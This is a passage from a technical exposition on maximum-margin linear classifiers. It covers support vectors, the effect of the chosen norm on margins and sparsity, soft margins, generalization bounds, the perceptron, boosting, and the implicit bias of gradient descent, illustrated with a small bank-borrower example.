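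The choice of origin does not affect the margin, because adding the same vector to every point moves both hulls together. The direction of w also stays the same, and only b changes. Ho-Nguyen and colleagues use this property in an algorithm for records that arrive one at a time. It stores only x+ and x−, and when a new record has too small a margin, it finds the closest pair again using those two points and the new one. If each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, the algorithm makes at most two mistakes. The perceptron, an older method that adjusts the weights after each error, can make arbitrarily many mistakes on such data.

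### Support vectors

The tight points, called support vectors, satisfy y(w·x + b) = 1 in the second convex form and lie on the edges of the corridor. For the four borrowers, they are (4, 6), (6, 4) and (2, 3). The fourth borrower, at (3, 1), has a functional margin of 1.4 and does not contribute to x+ or x−. The bank could delete that record, or move it anywhere outside the corridor on its own side, without changing the solution. With d features, some set of at most d + 1 support vectors is enough to determine γ*, however many records there are.

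Adding a record whose functional margin is at least 1 leaves the hyperplane optimal, and so does deleting a record that is not a support vector. When a new record did require a new solution, Pedroso and Murata started the solver from the old solution, and updating took 2% to 14% of the time needed to solve from scratch.

Under Euclidean distance, w is proportional to x+ − x−, so it is a weighted sum of the support vectors. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) gives this as the origin of the name. For ℓp distance with p strictly between 1 and infinity, each weight in w has the sign of the corresponding entry of x+ − x−, and its size is proportional to that entry's absolute value raised to the power p − 1. This makes w proportional to x+ − x− only when p = 2.

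### Two points, three boundaries

The smallest useful dataset has one point in each class. Let x+ = (2, 1) have label +1 and x− = (0, 0) have label −1. Each hull is a single point, so γ* = ||(2, 1)||/2. The best w is the one for which w·(2, 1) = ||(2, 1)|| ||w||_*.

| Distance norm | Length of (2, 1) | γ* | w | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1.5 | (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | √5 | √5/2 ≈ 1.12 | (2, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 |
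| ℓ∞ | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | x₁ = 1 |

All three lines pass through the midpoint (1, 0.5), but their slopes differ. Under ℓ∞, a mover can change both features at once, so putting weight on the second feature increases the mover's reach proportionally more than it increases the separation of the points. Under ℓ1, the mover's reach depends only on the largest weight, so raising the second weight to match the first increases the separation without increasing the reach. As p increases from 1 to infinity, the line rotates steadily from the ℓ1 solution to the ℓ∞ solution. At p = 3, for example, w is proportional to (4, 1).

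A hyperplane chosen using the wrong norm has a smaller margin than the largest possible. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 has an ℓ∞ margin of 1.5/2 = 0.75, where the largest possible is 1. The line x₁ = 1 has an ℓ1 margin of 1, where the largest possible is 1.5.

Pedroso and Murata draw the same pattern for the points (0, 1) and (2, 0), with the ℓ∞ boundary closer to an axis and the ℓ1 boundary closer to 45 degrees. They also point out that the three solutions approach one another as more data narrow the range of separating hyperplanes. For the four borrowers, all three norms already give the same boundary, savings + years = 7.5, with margins of 2.5 for ℓ1, 1.77 for ℓ2 and 1.25 for ℓ∞.

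### When the best hyperplane is not unique

A norm is strictly convex if its unit ball has no flat parts, so the midpoint of any two different vectors of length 1 has length below 1. Every ℓp norm with 1 < p < ∞ is strictly convex. Shen and colleagues show that the maximum-margin hyperplane is unique under any strictly convex norm.

Suppose two solutions had different weights, both of dual norm 1. Because the smallest functional margin is concave, it would be at least γ* for the average of the two solutions. But the average's weights would have dual norm below 1, so scaling the average up to norm 1 would give a margin above γ*, which is impossible. The weights must therefore be the same, and they determine the offset. The closest pair x+ and x− may still not be unique. If the two hulls have parallel sides facing each other, for example, many pairs are equally close, but they all give the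 same hyperplane.

The argument fails for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Suppose the positive point moves to x+ = (2, 0) while x− stays at (0, 0). Under ℓ1 distance, every w = (1, s) with |s| ≤ 1 has dual norm 1 and, with b = −1, gives a margin of 1. The boundaries x₁ + sx₂ = 1 all pass through (1, 0) and tilt up to 45 degrees either side of vertical. A new point at (0, 3) has a score of 3s − 1, so some of these classifiers label it positive and others label it negative, even though they have the same margin. Which classifier the solver returns depends on its algorithm.

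For these two points, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ both give the unique answer w = (1, 0). If the positive point is at (1, 1) instead, every w = (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1 is optimal for ℓ∞.

### Which distances give sparse weights

A weight vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero, so that the classifier ignores most features. Maximising the margin in ℓ∞ distance tends to produce sparse weights, because it minimises the sum of their absolute values. In the two-point example, the ℓ∞ solution ignores the second feature. With n training points, some optimal ℓ∞ solution has at most n nonzero weights, even if there are thousands of features. Maximising the margin in ℓ1 distance minimises only the largest absolute weight, so it tends to produce many weights of equal absolute value.

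The "1-norm" in *1-norm Support Vector Machines*, by Zhu, Rosset and colleagues, is the norm applied to the weights, so the method measures distance with ℓ∞. They argue that it may have an advantage over the standard support vector machine when many features are redundant noise. *The Doubly Regularized Support Vector Machine* explains statistically why the 1-norm penalty produces sparse weights. Penalising the sum of absolute weights corresponds to a double-exponential prior on the weights. This prior has heavier tails than the normal prior that corresponds to the Euclidean penalty, which reflects a greater tendency to produce a few large weights and leave others at zero.

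A learner can also impose sparsity directly. *A Unified Optimization Framework for Multiclass Classification with Structured Hyperplane Arrangements* (2025) allows hyperplanes with exactly one nonzero weight, which are easy to explain. However, the set of such weight vectors is not convex, so this approach loses the main computational advantage of the two forms above.

### Soft margins and the hinge loss

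One mislabelled record can make a large dataset inseparable and leave the second convex form with no solution. The soft-margin version allows points to violate their constraints, at a price. The hinge loss of a point is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)}.

It is zero for a point on or beyond its own edge of the corridor, between 0 and 1 for a correctly classified point inside the corridor, and at least 1 for a point on the boundary or on the wrong side. Dividing it by ||w||_* gives the distance the point would have to move to reach its edge. The problem becomes

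minimise ||w||_* + C × (the sum of the hinge losses),

where C is a positive number that the learner chooses. A large C makes violations expensive, and a small C accepts more of them in return for a wider corridor. Many authors square the norm or raise it to another power, which changes the meaning of a particular C but not the range of trade-offs available.

For separable data, any C above 1/(2γ*) gives the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. For the two points (2, 1) and (0, 0) under ℓ2, that threshold is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Below it, the optimal solution is w = 0, with a total hinge loss of 2.

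The hinge loss keeps the problem convex, and the programme remains linear, quadratic or conic. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* also covers the 0/1 loss, which counts violations regardless of size, and the ramp loss, which caps the loss from each point. Neither is convex. The hinge loss has no cap, so a single distant outlier can strongly affect the boundary.

The hull picture also applies to the soft-margin machine, but with smaller hulls. Bennett and Bredensteiner showed that this machine separates reduced convex hulls, which contain only those weighted averages in which no single point has more than a set share of the weight. This limit makes the hulls shrink away from outliers. *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* (Crisp and Burges, 1999) describes a related version of the machine in the same way and calls the smaller sets soft convex hulls.

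Suppose a fifth borrower, at (6, 6), defaulted. The defaulters' hull now contains (5, 5), the midpoint between the two borrowers who repaid, so no line separates the classes. If we cap each record's weight at one half, the hull of the borrowers who repaid shrinks to the point (5, 5). The defaulters' hull shrinks to a triangle with corners at (2.5, 2), (4, 4.5) and (4.5, 3.5), which doesn't contain (5, 5). The triangle's closest point to (5, 5) is (4, 4.5). The perpendicular bisector of the segment joining these two points, 2 × savings + years = 13.75, classifies the original four borrowers correctly and misclassifies only the new defaulter.

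Shrinking the hulls of two classes doesn't always separate them. In the earlier inseparable example, one class contains (1, 1) and (3, 3), the other contains (1, 3) and (3, 1), and both average (2, 2). Every reduced hull contains its class's average, so the two hulls meet however much they shrink. The total hinge loss is at least 4 for every hyperplane, and w = 0 with b = 0 achieves this minimum. The soft-margin solution is therefore w = 0 for every C, in any norm, whereas Mangasarian's criterion gives a line that misclassifies only one of the four points.

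### Experiments with ℓp support vector machines

Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía tested soft-margin machines with several norms on five public datasets. They name each machine by the norm on its weights, so their ℓ4/3 machine measures distance with ℓ4 and their ℓ3 machine with ℓ3/2. The table lists the distance norms and gives the average, over ten splits of the data, of the percentage of held-out records that a linear boundary classified correctly.

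| Dataset | Records | Features | ℓ3/2 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ4 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart disease) | 303 | 13 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 83.8 |
| Housing | 506 | 13 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 24 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Colon | 62 | 2,000 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| Page blocks | 5,472 | 10 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

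No norm is best in every case. The largest gap, five percentage points on the colon data, is about three of its 62 samples. Pedroso and Murata also found small differences, as did Audet and colleagues in most of their results for a different criterion. A learner therefore has little reason to choose a norm for accuracy alone, and better reason to choose it based on how the points are likely to move.

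The norm made a much larger difference to the number of features used. On the colon data, the ℓ∞ machine gave nonzero weights to 1.6% of the 2,000 features, or about 33. The share was 46% for ℓ4, 90% for ℓ2 and 99% for ℓ3/2. For the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, a weight is exactly zero only if the corresponding weighted sum over the support vectors is too, so many of the zeros for ℓ4 are probably weights too small for the solver to distinguish from zero. Training on these data took 0.05 seconds for ℓ2, 0.35 for ℓ∞ and between 14 and 21 for each of the others.

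Blanco and colleagues also fitted curved boundaries. Under Euclidean distance, the usual method is the kernel trick, which replaces each point with a longer list of features, such as products of the original ones, and looks for a hyperplane in the space of those features. The Euclidean problem depends on the data only through products of pairs of points, so a function called a kernel can compute those products directly, without writing out the longer lists. For other norms, products of pairs are not enough. Blanco and colleagues define multidimensional kernels, which combine more than two points at a time, but the number of pieces the resulting problem splits into can grow exponentially with the number of features. In their experiments they therefore wrote out the extra features, up to products of four.

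The extra flexibility often led to overfitting when the features were plain products. On the German credit data, products of up to three features raised accuracy on the training records from about 79% to 100%, but lowered it on held-out records from 76% to between 69% and 72%. A second set of features, scaled to approximate the Gaussian kernel, reached 79% on the held-out records.

Blanco and colleagues report that at least one non-Euclidean machine beat a standard Gaussian-kernel machine on four of the five datasets. The comparison favours their method because they tried many combinations of norm and features, chose the best by held-out accuracy, and compared it with a single competitor. On the housing data, the winning score was 85.36% against 85.35%.

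## Why the maximum-margin classifier is the benchmark for unmanipulated data

When applicants alter their features, the bank has to learn from the altered versions. Shen and colleagues judge such a learner partly by how close its classifier comes to a benchmark, the maximum-margin classifier for the applicants' true features. The learner cannot compute this benchmark directly because it never sees the true features, but researchers who generate the data can compute it.

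For the definition, Shen and colleagues cite a standard textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2018), *Foundations of Machine Learning*, which measures distance with the Euclidean norm. Shen and colleagues allow any norm. They also take the smallest margin over every feature vector an agent could have, and assume that some hyperplane separates all of them with a positive margin. Their benchmark therefore makes no mistakes when everyone reports truthfully. So do many other hyperplanes, and the case for this one rests on how much movement it tolerates and on what its margin implies about new data. (Closeness to the benchmark also has a clear meaning only if there is a single best hyperplane, which every ℓp norm with p strictly between 1 and infinity guarantees and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ do not.)

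### Tolerance for movement

The maximum-margin classifier still classifies every training point correctly after the point moves any distance less than γ* in any direction. No other hyperplane allows every point to move as far. Mohri and colleagues call it the "safest" choice because it correctly classifies any new point within γ* of a training point with the same label. Neither guarantee depends on probability or on the number of features.

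Maximizing the margin protects the point closest to the boundary, but it can reduce the margins of other points. The bank's first rule, with w = (3, 4) and b = −24, gave the four borrowers Euclidean margins of 2.4, 2, 1.2 and 2.2. The maximum-margin line, savings + years = 7.5, gives them 1.77, 1.77, 1.77 and 2.47. Both borrowers who repaid are now closer to the boundary, and the average margin falls from 1.95 to 1.94. A bank that cared about the typical borrower would have no reason to switch, but one that expected any borrower to move by up to 1.5 would, because the first rule could then misclassify the defaulter at (2, 3).

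An applicant who resembles none of the past borrowers may lie further than γ* from all of them, in which case this argument gives no guarantee. Predictions about such applicants need an assumption about where new data come from.

### Test error and support vectors

The usual assumption is that training points and new points are drawn independently from one distribution. A classifier's test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new point. The classical bound on test error depends on the number of features, d. With 10,000 training points and 100 features, Mohri and colleagues' version of the bound allows the test error to exceed the training error by about 34 percentage points, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. The bound is useless when there are more features than training points.

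The number of support vectors gives a different bound on the test error. Suppose the bank deletes each record in turn, retrains on the rest, and tests the new classifier on the deleted record. Averaged over random samples, the share of deleted records that are misclassified equals the average test error of a classifier trained on one record fewer. Deleting a record that is not a support vector leaves the hyperplane where it was, so only support vectors can be misclassified. This average test error is therefore at most the average share of records that are support vectors.

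For the four borrowers, that share is three quarters, which is a weak bound. If the bank deletes each borrower in turn and retrains, every new line classifies the deleted borrower correctly.

Mohri and colleagues also point out that an average doesn't show how much the error varies between samples. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) addresses this by proving that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of the maximum-margin classifier on separable data is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of training points. Up to a constant factor, no learner can have a better bound that depends only on d, n and δ. The bound still depends on the number of features, and removing that dependence requires using the margin.

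### A margin bound for any norm

Suppose every feature vector has length at most R in the distance norm, and consider hyperplanes through the origin whose weights have dual norm 1. Let s(γ) be the share of training points with geometric margin at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such hyperplane and every γ between 0 and R satisfy

test error ≤ s(γ) + 4κR/(γ√n) + √(ln log₂(2R/γ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

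Mohri and colleagues prove this for Euclidean distance, where κ = 1. The argument for other norms is the same except for the value of κ.

The first term counts points that the hyperplane misclassifies or only narrowly classifies correctly, and it is zero for the maximum-margin classifier at any γ below γ*. The third term accounts for choosing γ after seeing the data, and the fourth for unlucky samples. With 10,000 records, R/γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, each adds only about 0.01. The second term matters most, and it depends on R/γ. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, gives a bound that depends on a similar ratio, the largest allowed length of the weights divided by the margin.

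The factor κR/√n is an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the hyperplanes can fit random labels. If random labels are easy to fit, a good fit to the true labels is weak evidence that the classifier will do well on new data. To define the complexity, we replace each label with a coin flip σ_i, equal to +1 or −1, and find the weights whose scores agree best with the flips. By duality, the best average agreement is the length of (σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ)/n in the distance norm, and the Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that length.

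For Euclidean distance, the expected squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths ||x_i||², because the products of different coin flips average to zero. This is at most nR², so the expected length after dividing by n is at most R/√n, regardless of the number of features. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of this step. The bound is also divided by γ because we replace the count of errors with a loss that falls steadily from 1 at the boundary to 0 at margin γ, so its slope is 1/γ.

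*On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari) calculates κ for ℓ∞ distance and for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 2. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) adds the distances with p < 2. The last column assumes 1,000 features and at least 1,000 records.

| Distance norm | Norm on the weights | κ | κ for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
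| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | √d if n ≥ d | 31.6 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ4 | ℓ4/3 | √3 | 1.7 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | √(2 ln 2d) | 3.9 |

The common claim that margin bounds do not depend on dimension is therefore true for ℓ2, nearly true for ℓ∞ and false for ℓ1. Under ℓ∞ distance, the length of the random sum is its largest entry in absolute value, and the largest of d random totals grows slowly with d. A million features raise κ only to 5.4. Awasthi and colleagues show that this logarithmic dependence on d cannot be removed, although their example has 2ⁿ features for n points, which they call unrealistic. Under ℓ1 distance, the length is the sum of the entries' absolute values. If each point has one nonzero feature and the points are spread evenly over the features, Awasthi and colleagues' lower bound also grows with √d.

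The norm affects R and γ as well as κ, so ℓ2 can give a worse bound than ℓ∞ despite its smaller κ. Suppose there are 10,000 borrower records with 1,000 features, each +1 or −1, so that R is 1 in ℓ∞ and 31.6 in ℓ2. If one feature always matches the label, the classifier that uses only that feature has a margin of 1 in both norms. The second term of the bound is then 0.16 for ℓ∞ and 1.26 for ℓ2, and a bound above 1 is worthless. If instead 60% of each borrower's features match the label and the classifier weights all features equally, the term is 0.78 for ℓ∞ and 0.20 for ℓ2. ℓ∞ is therefore better suited to problems where a few features matter, and ℓ2 to those where many matter a little.

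An offset changes little, since allowing any b between −R and R adds at most 1 to κ. A more serious limit is that the data may not have large margins. Mohri and colleagues note that, when d is large compared with n, every learner has some distribution on which it can have a high error. The margin bound does not help on such a distribution, because too many points have small margins. Even when the data are separable, a hyperplane with a larger margin has a better error guarantee, but one with a smaller margin may still make fewer mistakes on new data.

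### The tightest bounds for Euclidean margins

For separable data, the second term above shrinks too slowly as n grows. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove a sharper bound for Euclidean distance. (A halfspace is the region on one side of a hyperplane.) Write N for nγ²/R² and s for s(γ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every hyperplane through the origin has a test error of at most

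s + c[√(s(ln(e/s)/N + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eN)/N + ln(e/δ)/n]

for every γ with N ≥ 1, where c is a constant that does not depend on the data.

If s is zero, the square root disappears and the margin term is of order ln(eN)/N. With 10,000 records and R/γ = 10, N is 100 and ln(eN)/N is about 0.056 before multiplying by c. The corresponding term in the earlier bound is 0.4.

The proof also explains why the bound does not depend on the dimension d. It multiplies the points and the weights by a random matrix that reduces them to k dimensions, then rounds the weights to a grid. When the margin is large, this rarely changes a decision, and the required k depends on the margin and the sample instead of on d. A finite grid then replaces infinitely many hyperplanes. Grønlund and colleagues used this method in 2020 but counted every decision changed by rounding as a loss. Larsen and Schalburg show that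 the changes on the training sample and on new data largely cancel.

Their bound matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues had already proved, so for hyperplanes in general the trade-off between margin, misfit and sample size is now known up to a constant. The value of that constant is still unknown, as is the trade-off for other norms.

The lower bound also shows that some hyperplanes with margin γ have an error of order ln(N)/N. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) proves that the maximum-margin classifier does not incur this logarithmic factor. Its test error on separable data is at most a constant times R²/(nγ*²) + ln(1/δ)/n, and no learner can guarantee a better rate in terms of the margin. This result supports the benchmark more strongly than the bounds that cover all hyperplanes, because it concerns the maximum-margin classifier itself.

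### Novikoff's theorem

The margin also limits how many mistakes the perceptron, a much simpler learner, can make. The perceptron uses no offset, starts with w = 0, and sees one point at a time. When it gets a point wrong, it replaces w with w + yx. If every point has Euclidean length at most R, and some hyperplane through the origin separates the points with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many points it sees and in whatever order.

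Novikoff's *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963) gave a short proof of a result that others had already proved several times. The proof compares two rates of growth. Let u be the unit vector of weights that achieves margin γ. Each mistake increases w·u by y(u·x), which is at least γ. After k mistakes, w·u is at least kγ, so the length of w is at least kγ.

For the upper bound, each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) + ||x||². The first term is zero or negative because the perceptron got the point wrong, and the second is at most R². After k mistakes the squared length is therefore at most kR². Combining this with the lower bound gives k²γ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ (R/γ)².

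Savings and years are again recorded as differences from $4,000 and three years. The borrowers who repaid are at (0, 3) and (2, 1), and the defaulters are at (−2, 0) and (−1, −2). The longest vector has length 3. The best line through the origin has weights proportional to (3, 2) and a margin of 6/√13, about 1.66, so the limit is 3.25, which means at most three mistakes. If the borrowers arrive in the order listed, the perceptron makes only one mistake, on the first defaulter. It ends with w = (2, 0), which approves anyone with at least $4,000 in savings.

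That rule classifies all four borrowers correctly, but its margin is zero because the borrower at (0, 3) is on the boundary. The theorem uses the largest margin to measure how hard the data are to classify, but the perceptron need not find the hyperplane that achieves it. A version of the perceptron for strategic agents has a similar guarantee, but it need not find the maximum-margin hyperplane either.

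Hanneke and Kontorovich show that the perceptron's final classifier, after it has cycled through the data until it makes no more mistakes, has the same R²/(nγ*²) rate as the maximum-margin classifier. A good error rate alone therefore does not single out the benchmark. (They also extend the mistake bound to hyperplanes with an offset by adding a constant feature, and give (R² + 1)/γ². The constant feature also reduces the margin, by a factor of √(1 + b²), so the proof gives that bound multiplied by 1 + b².)

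### The evidence from boosting

Boosting provided an early test of whether larger margins lead to lower error. It takes a weighted vote of many simple rules, each of which outputs +1 or −1. If we treat these outputs as features, the vote is a linear classifier, and its margin, as defined in the boosting literature, is the geometric margin in ℓ∞ distance. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, often keeps reducing its test error after its training error reaches zero. Schapire and colleagues proposed in 1998 that it does this by increasing the margins.

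Breiman tested this explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost designed to maximise the smallest margin. Arc-gv produced larger margins and, in almost every case, a higher test error. Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006), using 500 rounds of boosting and decision trees with 16 leaves as the simple rules. Each cell gives AdaBoost's result, then arc-gv's, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

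| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire replied that the comparison was unfair. The margin bound for boosting also depends on the complexity of the simple rules, and arc-gv chose deeper trees, which overfit more. Tree depth explains the results on some datasets better than on others. On the 1s and 7s, the depths were almost equal, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors on 5,000 test digits. The largest gap in error rate, on the ionosphere data, is only about one and a half records per split, because each test set had just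 36 records.

Reyzin and Schapire then removed the difference in complexity by using trees with a single split. AdaBoost still had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, although arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of them. This time AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's, because arc-gv had raised the margins of the worst few points by lowering those of most others. They point out that the bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, through s(γ), so it does not imply that arc-gv should have the lower test error.

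Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory. Their bound uses a different summary of the margins and is sharper than Breiman's bound, which uses the smallest margin. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which maximises the smallest margin by linear programming.

The bank's features are fixed, so the reply about deeper trees doesn't apply to it, but the point about the whole distribution of margins does. Among hyperplanes that separate the training data, the smallest margin alone is a poor guide to which will be most accurate. This weakens the case for the maximum-margin classifier as the best predictor. It doesn't affect the argument from movement, because the smallest margin determines whether every point can move a given distance without crossing the hyperplane.

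### One mislabelled point

Suppose a clerk adds a fifth record, for a borrower at (5, 4) who repaid, but mistakenly enters the borrower as a defaulter. A line can still separate the data, because the new point lies just below the segment joining the two borrowers recorded as having repaid. But the best line moves from savings + years = 7.5 to savings + years = 9.5, and γ* falls from 1.77 to 0.35, a fifth of its former size, which multiplies (R/γ*)² by 25. The bank now refuses an applicant with $4,000 and four years in the job, whom it would have approved before.

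The margin bounds suggest a remedy, since they let the learner ignore a few points. In a set of 10,000 records with one such error, ignoring the bad record and using a γ just under 1.77 adds only 0.0001 to s(γ), which raises the bound far less than lowering γ to 0.35, which makes the second term five times as large. Finding the hyperplane with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so in practice learners use the soft-margin machine and usually choose its penalty C by testing several values on held-out data.

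With a soft margin, the benchmark is no longer unique, because each value of C can give a different hyperplane. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that true features determine the label and that the two classes are separable. Real loan data may not satisfy these assumptions, since two borrowers with the same savings and years in the job can have different outcomes. For such data, anyone who reports a distance from the benchmark should also report how they chose C.

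### Units and the choice of norm

The benchmark also depends on the units. If the bank records savings in hundreds of dollars instead of thousands and keeps the unweighted Euclidean norm, the best line for the same four borrowers becomes 20 × savings + years = 73.5, with savings converted back to thousands. The decision then depends almost entirely on savings. An applicant with $3,000 and ten years in the job passes the original rule, with a total of 13 against a threshold of 7.5, but fails the new one, with 70 against 73.5.

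Changing the units has this effect because it changes the norm. If the bank also divided each change in savings by ten before computing the distance, it would recover the original line. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation is a common way to remove the dependence on units. Distance then depends on how much each feature varies between people, but a feature that varies widely may still be hard for any one person to change.

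When people or adversaries will move the points, the cost of moving supplies a better norm. Shen and colleagues assume that the learner knows this cost, so the norm is given in their setting and only one benchmark fits. When nobody has measured the cost, the norm is a modelling choice. The learner may make that choice without noticing, because some training algorithms implicitly maximise a margin in a norm that depends on the algorithm.

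## How training algorithms choose the norm of the margin

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, seeks weights w that minimise the logistic loss, the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training points. This objective contains no margin or norm, yet on separable data many algorithms that minimise it approach a maximum-margin hyperplane, and the algorithm determines the norm that defines the margin. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Most of their results omit the offset, so the hyperplanes below pass through the origin unless stated otherwise.

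### Why the weights grow without limit

We again record the four borrowers as differences from $4,000 and three years. The two who repaid are at (0, 3) and (2, 1), and the two who defaulted are at (−2, 0) and (−1, −2). The weights (3, 2) give them functional margins of 6, 8, 6 and 7, and a total loss of about 0.0062. Doubling the weights changes no decision but reduces the loss to about 0.000013. Doubling any separating weights reduces the loss in the same way, so no finite w minimises it.

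Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that on separable data the loss goes to zero, the length of w goes to infinity, and the direction of w converges to that of the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier.

This happens because a point with a large functional margin m moves w towards yx with a weight of about e^(−m). As w grows, all the margins grow in proportion, so the gaps between them widen and the points with the smallest margins eventually contribute almost all of the gradient. The limiting direction is therefore a non-negative combination of the vectors yx for those points alone, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier. For the borrowers, the solution scaled to a smallest functional margin of 1 is (1/2,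 1/3), or 1/9 of (0, 3) plus 1/4 of (2, 0).

The same reasoning gives the speed. If the smallest functional margin is g, the gradient has a size of order e^(−g), so g grows at a rate of order e^(−g), and after t steps it is about ln t. Soudry and colleagues' exact statement is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution with smallest functional margin 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than ln ln t.

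Convergence to the maximum margin is slow. Ignoring the remainder, after a million steps the defaulter at (−1, −2), who is not a support vector, still has a tenth of the weight of each support vector in the gradient. The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving the gap that remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps in total.

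Slow growth in w also makes the loss on validation data misleading. If the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a validation point, the loss on that point grows in proportion to ln t, even though the classifier's decisions may be improving. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

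Adding the offset as a constant feature distorts the result here too, because gradient descent then keeps ||w||² + b² small instead of ||w||². For the borrowers in these units, gradient descent would converge to the line 11 × savings + 9 × years = 2.5, which has a margin of 1.72 instead of the largest possible 1.77.

### Steepest descent in any norm

Gradient descent measures the length of its steps with the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent allows any norm N on the weights and moves in the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of N. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied steepest descent on separable data with the exponential loss e^(−y w·x). They proved that, from any starting point and with small enough steps, the margin, which is the smallest value of y(w·x)/N(w) over the training examples, converges to its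 maximum over all w.

The argument is short when the steps are infinitesimal. Let γ* be the largest possible value of the smallest y(w·x)/N(w), and let u be weights with N(u) = 1 that reach it. Moving w along u raises every functional margin by at least γ* per unit of distance, so the logarithm of the loss falls by at least γ* per unit. It falls at least as fast along the steepest direction. After w has moved a total distance S, measured by N, the loss is therefore at most its initial value times e^(−γ*S). Each point's loss is at most the total, so every functional margin is at least γ*S minus a constant. Since N(w) is at most S plus a constant, the smallest y(w·x)/N(w) tends to γ* as S grows.

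The solution that steepest descent reaches depends partly on whether the loss has an exponential tail. Gunasekar and colleagues found that with the squared loss, which has no such tail, the solution can depend on the step size, and even infinitesimal steps need not lead to the solution of smallest norm.

If N is the ℓ1 norm, the steepest step changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative, so steepest descent becomes coordinate descent. AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. With small steps, it is guaranteed to converge to the maximum-margin vote. Choosing the best step length at every round can make the steps too large for this guarantee to apply, and AdaBoost may then converge to a vote with a smaller margin. This helps to explain how arc-gv could find larger minimum margins than AdaBoost.

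### The norm on the weights is the dual norm

Papers on implicit bias name a margin after N, the norm on the weights. The geometric margin divides by this norm, so N is the dual norm ||·||_*, and distance in feature space is measured in the dual of N. An "ℓ∞ max-margin" algorithm therefore maximises ℓ1 distance.

Suppose the training set is the single point (2, 1) with label +1 and each algorithm starts from w = 0. Sign descent, which is steepest descent with N = ℓ∞, moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The table gives the direction each algorithm reaches and the point's distance from the resulting boundary.

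| Algorithm | N | w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent gives the largest ℓ1 distance and the smallest ℓ∞ distance. A learner who expects an adversary to shift every feature slightly, and who picks an "ℓ∞" optimiser for protection, gets the least suitable of the three. (Adversarial training, which puts the adversary's moves into the loss, lets the learner choose the distance directly.)

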